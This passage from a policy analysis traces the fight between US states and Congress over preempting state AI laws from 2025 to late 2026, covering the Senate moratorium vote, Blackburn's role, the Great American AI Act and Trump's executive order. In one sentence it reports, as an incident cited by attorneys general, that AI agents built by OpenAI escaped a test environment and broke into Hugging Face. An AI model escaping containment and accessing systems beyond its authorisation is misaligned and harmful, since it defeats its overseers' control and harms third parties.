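Frontier safety is a favourable example for the states, however, because in other areas they regulate quite different things. Some restrict AI in political advertising, some limit how insurers use it to decide health claims, and Colorado passed a broad law against AI discrimination in housing, employment and education, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported in December. A small company that sells hiring software nationwide has more reason to complain about a patchwork of state laws than OpenAI does.

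### When Congress offered something in return

The Great American AI Act tested whether state legislators would accept preemption if it came with federal rules. Jay Obernolte, who had backed the moratorium, released the draft on 4 June 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In an article quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), they wrote that AI's risks "don't stop at state lines".

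The bipartisan draft would require safety plans, incident reports and outside audits from large frontier developers. In exchange, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States would keep their generally applicable laws and their laws on how people use AI. Most of the laws that officials had defended in 2025, such as those on rent-setting and election deepfakes, would therefore remain enforceable.

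Even so, 203 state legislators from 42 states objected, led by a Massachusetts Democrat and an Ohio Republican, according to MacKenzie's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI*. StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal* reports that 51 of them had also signed the 2025 letter.

The legislators complained that the draft would override state laws "without implementing a federal framework to replace current state protections". This is wrong about frontier safety, because the draft copies much of what the three states require and its audit requirements go further than anything in California or New York. The complaint is more accurate for other laws. Trahan's office said the draft would preempt California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The Future of Privacy Forum's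 account of the federal duties includes nothing equivalent.

The legislators also expected companies to argue in court for a broad reading of "development". The Future of Privacy Forum partly shares this concern. A law about how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably be safe, but a law that forces changes in how a model is trained or tested might not be. Skrmetti had earlier raised the same concern about exceptions in a much broader bill.

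The reaction suggests that the groups behind the letters objected to more than the lack of federal rules. Brad Carson of ARI had been open to roughly this kind of deal in 2025, but he called the draft's preemption a "generational mistake" because states could no longer go beyond the federal rules. His position is coherent, since new risks may appear within three years and Congress may not respond. But it is harder to satisfy than Brown's, and few preemption bills could satisfy it.

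### A division of labour

On 24 September 2026, 26 AGs asked for federal rules themselves. They cited incidents including one in July, when AI agents built by OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The AGs called for federal oversight of safety testing and international cooperation to pace AI development, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026). They also wanted a ban on preemption and full authority for states to enforce the federal protections.

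This was a substantial concession that states could not manage frontier development alone. The appeal was also less bipartisan than the one in 2025. Of the 24 state AGs who signed, only Oklahoma's was a Republican, and Tennessee and New Hampshire, whose AGs had co-led the earlier letter, did not sign. The absence of other Republicans doesn't show that they had come to accept preemption, since they may have disliked the call to slow AI development more than the defence of state law.

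The governors made a more bipartisan attempt. Wes Moore, Maryland's Democratic governor and chair of the National Governors Association, began forming a group on AI because, he said, governors "cannot just sit on our hands" while Washington did nothing (Sloan, 2026, *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction*). The group published its principles on 22 November. Its leaders included Utah's Spencer Cox, one of the 17 Republicans who had written to Congress in 2025.

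The governors proposed that the federal government handle national and international risks from AI development, while states protect residents and govern how people and organisations use AI, as Stanciuc reported in *‘Humans must stay in control’* (2026). They also wanted federal and state rules not to duplicate or conflict with each other. The National Governors Association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026) aims, among other things, to make state frameworks more consistent, so the governors evidently took seriously the complaint that state laws form a patchwork.

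Their division of federal and state authority is close to the one in Obernolte and Trahan's draft, and a strict version of it would leave the subject of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 to the federal government. The governors did not go as far as that strict version. *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (Charles, 2026), an article critical of the governors, reports that they urged Congress to be careful about overriding state laws and will judge any preemption proposal against the NGA's existing principles of federalism.

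## How far did state officials move Senate Republicans?

State officials probably changed few Republican senators' minds. But the Senate was so evenly split that one senator could decide the outcome, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee cared a great deal about her state's ELVIS Act, which the moratorium threatened. She agreed to a compromise with Ted Cruz on 29 June 2025 and abandoned it the next day. Accounts of the moratorium's defeat differ mainly over why she abandoned it.

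### Republican opponents and waverers

On 18 June, Blackburn and Cantwell held a press conference with attorneys general Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee and Nick Brown of Washington. Skrmetti warned that a moratorium would leave Americans "at the mercy of the judgment of big tech", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *State Attorneys General Tell Congress*. Blackburn supported the budget bill as a whole but said the moratorium was "not the type of thing that we put into reconciliation bills", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Senators Oppose 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulation*.

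At least three other Republican senators opposed the moratorium. Ron Johnson of Wisconsin said he was "not a real fan of the federal government" and wanted to let states experiment, according to a newsletter from The Hill reposted by Spiegelstuff (2025). Josh Hawley of Missouri told the same reporters that he was worried about AI's effect on jobs. Rand Paul of Kentucky, who wanted to defend states' rights, told The Texas Tribune he would support an amendment to remove the provision.

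State officials probably had little influence on Johnson's and Paul's positions. No Republican governor or AG from Wisconsin or Kentucky signed either of the main letters to Congress, and both senators were generally suspicious of federal power. Hawley had promised to fight the moratorium weeks before Missouri's governor signed one of the letters.

With Blackburn, Hawley, Paul and Johnson, the Democrats had exactly the four Republicans they needed to strike the moratorium. Without Blackburn the vote would have been 50 to 50, and an amendment fails on a tie.

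The undecided senators are a better test of the states' influence. Privacy Daily's *Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won't Impact Tennessee Copyright Law* (2025) quotes four Republicans who were still weighing the question or leaning towards Cruz on 26 June:

- Lindsey Graham of South Carolina wanted uniform rules, but Blackburn had told him the text might deny copyright protections. He was trying to get her and Cruz to settle the point.
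- Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming said she nearly always favoured states' rights but preferred the moratorium here. She expected to stay with Cruz if he was right that it would spare laws like the ELVIS Act.
- Steve Daines of Montana thought both sides had a good argument.
- Chuck Grassley of Iowa had not thought about it much. He leaned towards preemption because he had seen the trouble that differing state rules caused in agriculture.

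At least two senators from other states were therefore thinking about Tennessee's law, though Graham had heard about the problem from Blackburn. The governors of all four senators' states signed the Republican governors' letter the next day. We can't tell whether the letter influenced any of the four, because they all later voted with nearly the whole Senate to strike the moratorium.

Cruz insisted that the moratorium "explicitly and unambiguously excluded" the ELVIS Act, because it did not cover generally applicable laws. In a post quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, Skrmetti thanked the drafters for their revisions but wrote that the text still created "too much risk for existing Tennessee laws", including the ELVIS Act and the state's privacy law. His post is the best evidence that an AG affected the negotiations, because Blackburn would have found it hard to defend Cruz's text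 in Tennessee after the state's own Republican AG had called it too risky.

She had proposed a two-year pause instead, but Cruz dismissed it. On 27 June her office said she had tried "to no avail" to reach a solution with him and would offer an amendment to remove the provision, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025).

### The compromise and its collapse

Two days later Blackburn and Cruz reached a deal after all. It cut the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted state laws on children's online safety and on people's images and likenesses, but kept the link to federal broadband funding, as Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. State laws qualified for the exemptions only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

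A coalition of over 130 organizations (2025) argued in a 30 June letter to Senate leaders that this condition would undo the exemptions. Many of these laws burden AI by design, because states wrote them to deal with it. The coalition wrote that the ELVIS Act was "certain to have a disproportionate impact on AI".

"Certain" is too strong, because a judge might have reasoned that Congress would not exempt likeness laws by name and then take the exemption away from nearly all of them. But the coalition had found a serious flaw, since Tennessee could have been sure of its law only after winning in court. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* also quotes the National Conference of State Legislatures restating its opposition.

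*The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, Nguyen's article for The Verge, gives the most detailed account of 30 June. At 8 a.m. Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer who runs the Article III Project, asked Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, for the first hour of Bannon's show *War Room* to attack the compromise. Bannon called Blackburn after the segment and promised her his audience's support. By 2 p.m. lobbyists were hearing that she would move to strike the provision. Bannon announced at about 6 p.m. that she had left the deal, and she confirmed it two hours later.

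At 9 p.m. Blackburn filed an amendment with Cantwell to remove the moratorium entirely. Susan Collins, a moderate Republican from Maine, then signed on. When the Senate voted after 4 a.m. on 1 July, only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep the moratorium.

### Why did Blackburn withdraw?

Blackburn gave state officials much of the credit. She said on the Senate floor that she and Cruz had failed to find a compromise that would "protect our governors, our state legislators, our attorney generals" and the House members who had raised concerns (Brodkin, 2025, *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*). A week later, in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children*, Blackburn (2025) cited the 37 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors who had objected. She also praised the ELVIS Act, Arkansas's laws on copyright and explicit images,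 and a North Dakota law against using AI-powered drones to stalk people.

Sanders, the Arkansas governor, credited her in turn with "leading the charge", according to Brown and O'Brien, and called the vote a "monumental win for Republican Governors". This exchange of praise is weak evidence about what changed her mind, because a senator who has just broken a deal with a committee chair would much rather cite 17 governors than a podcast as her reason.

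Her earlier behaviour is more convincing. She had defended the ELVIS Act on 18 June and kept raising it with colleagues. Axios reported that she was motivated mainly by support for Tennessee's AI laws and her long campaign for federal bills on children's online safety. Tennessee therefore influenced her more through the law than through any letter. Nashville's music industry had championed the ELVIS Act, so a Tennessee senator had good reason to protect it even if no attorney general had written to Congress.

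Republican staffers and conservative technology lobbyists, however, told Nguyen that the result was entirely due to Bannon and Davis. Davis claimed that 3,000 people had contacted their senators 9,000 times, an average of 90 contacts per senator. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* also links the collapse of the deal to angry messages that Bannon and others sent to Blackburn's office, but her spokesperson denied that Bannon had persuaded her.

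Bannon and Davis's campaign on *War Room* can't entirely explain Senate Republicans' opposition to the moratorium, because Blackburn had announced her plan to strike it three days before the campaign, and Hawley, Paul and Johnson had opposed it even earlier. The campaign may well explain why Blackburn abandoned the compromise within a day instead of asking Cruz for another draft. Nguyen's account of that day includes a call from Bannon but none from a governor or an attorney general.

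Child-safety groups were pressuring Blackburn at the same time. Chow (2025) reports in *Marsha Blackburn*, a TIME profile, that she withdrew after loud criticism, especially from those groups. The timing doesn't show how much they influenced her and how much Bannon did, and her statement that evening addressed concerns from both sides. She said the text was unacceptable to "those who need these protections the most" and could let technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". The coalition was concerned about children and artists, while Davis had complained about companies cancelling conservatives.

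The other explanations are weaker:

- The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, opposed the moratorium, according to the Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). That made it harder to dismiss the opposition as left-wing, but the article names no senator whom Heritage persuaded.
- Axios reported that tying the moratorium to broadband money "backfired", because groups warned that states could lose the whole $42 billion fund. But the compromise Blackburn accepted on 29 June still contained the link, so it is unlikely to be why she withdrew on 30 June.
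- Trump never publicly endorsed the compromise, though Cruz said the president had privately called it "a terrific agreement". Davis told the Associated Press that he had texted Trump advising him to stay neutral. Supporters were hoping for a statement at 1 a.m., by which time Collins had joined the opponents. If Johnson was still with them, they had 52 votes, and Trump would have had to win back two senators.

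The House also mattered, because it had passed its first version of the budget bill by a single vote. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, had promised to vote against the entire bill if it came back with the moratorium, which she said took away states' rights. Republican leaders therefore had a practical reason not to fight very hard for the provision.

None of these accounts links Blackburn's decision to her plans to run for governor. She announced her candidacy in August 2025, and Chow mentions it without suggesting that it influenced her. Both a candidate for governor and a senator seeking re-election would want to protect Tennessee's powers and its musicians.

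Blackburn probably opposed the moratorium because of the ELVIS Act, and Skrmetti's objections probably made her less willing to accept vague wording. The pressure on 30 June then seems to have either persuaded her to leave a deal that didn't clearly protect the act or given her an excuse to do so.

### Why the vote was 99 to 1

The Senate was far less united than the vote made it look. Lummis and Grassley had leaned towards the moratorium on 26 June, but five days later both voted to strike it. Cruz also voted to strike it, although it was his own provision. Brodkin reports that he endorsed Blackburn's amendment after acknowledging that "many of my colleagues would prefer not to vote on this matter".

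Once the moratorium was certain to lose, Republicans gained nothing by going on record for it. They also needed to reunite quickly, because the budget bill passed 51 to 50 later that day, with the vice president breaking the tie. Tillis opposed that bill and had just announced his retirement, so he had less reason than most to go along with his party.

A better estimate of real opposition is about 52 senators, counting the five Republicans who had come out against the moratorium and assuming all 47 Democrats would have voted to strike it.

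### The defence bill

In November 2025 House Republican leaders tried again to preempt state AI laws (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 19 November 2025). Majority Leader Steve Scalise wanted to add preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, which Congress almost always passes. This time Trump publicly asked Congress to include it, according to Insurance Journal.

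State officials reused their earlier methods. More than 290 legislators sent a letter on 24 November, according to MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*, although the party figures in that announcement add up to only 280. The attorneys general of New York, North Carolina, Utah and New Hampshire led a second letter the next day, with 36 signatories. Insurance Journal counted 35 states and the District of Columbia, but the National Association of Attorneys General's list includes three territories as well as the District, which leaves 32 states.

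| | May and June 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| States whose AG signed | 37 | 32 |
| Republican state AGs | 15 | 11 |
| Republican legislators | 130 | 103 |
| Democratic legislators | 129 | 176 |
| States with a legislator who signed | 50 | 43 |

Most of the Republican AGs who signed the May letter signed again in November, but five did not: those of Arkansas, North Dakota, Oklahoma, South Dakota and Virginia. Idaho's Republican AG signed only in November. Colorado's Democratic AG, Phil Weiser, did not sign in November either, although he had helped lead the first letter. The five Republicans may have been less willing to sign once Trump had taken a side, but AGs skip joint letters for many reasons.

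Congress left preemption out of the defence bill. Hawley, Blackburn and Johnson again sided with state authority, according to IBTimes UK's *Republicans Split Over AI Rules*. Trump's public support was not enough to get preemption through Congress, which weakens the theory that it failed in July because he stayed silent. But state officials had not necessarily won over more Republicans. The defence bill was not a reconciliation bill, so Senate Democrats could have filibustered it without any Republican help.

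Blackburn did not oppose preemption in general, and in December she proposed her own federal framework, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Davis praised it as "a single, constitutional framework" and wanted to end the patchwork of state laws, according to her office's *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Her proposal was consistent with her position in July that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed its own protections. State officials agreed with her on that, but many of them also wanted to keep their powers after Congress had passed those protections.

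### The executive order and what followed

Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge the laws in court and directed the Commerce Department to identify those it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose part of their remaining broadband money, a penalty similar to one Cruz had tried to enact by statute. The order also called for a federal preemption bill that would exempt state child-safety laws. Cruz had offered Blackburn a similar exemption in June.

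The order did not cancel any state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that EPIC, a privacy organisation, has contested every federal preemption move since then. EPIC is right that a president can't displace a state law just by signing an order. Its claim that no agency can erase state AI laws is weaker, because a federal regulation can preempt state law if Congress has given the agency enough authority.

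Six months after Trump's warning, states were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The pressure may have worked better in Republican states, where several bills stalled in the spring of 2026. One was a Utah bill by Republican Doug Fiefia that would have required AI companies to publish safety and child-protection plans. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns*, Brad Carson of ARI wondered whether the people who decide which bills advance would "get intimidated". Bills also fail for local reasons, so the administration's effect is hard to measure.

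The Justice Department has also filed in support of a company suing a state. Elon Musk's xAI sued Minnesota on 27 July 2026 over its ban on AI "nudification", the generation of realistic nude images from pictures of clothed people, arguing that the ban violates the First Amendment, as Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. The ban carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. Opposing it was awkward for the administration because White House officials had said they supported safeguards against deepfakes, though they wanted the rules to be federal.

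On 4 September a federal judge refused to suspend Minnesota's ban on image "nudification", mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* quotes him as finding "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state. But he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its free-speech claim, and the company has appealed, so the ruling gives little indication of how other state AI laws would fare.

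Congress had not passed a preemption law by early December 2026. The main proposals now offer much more in return for preemption than the 2025 moratorium did. They include the Great American AI Act in the House and a bill drafted by Senate negotiators. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the Senate bill would override state AI laws, but would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models.

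Smith (2026) argues in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democratic gains in the November midterms could make a federal standard more likely without ending the patchwork of state AI laws. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that Trump could veto a bill he thought too strict. Any bill still unfinished when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
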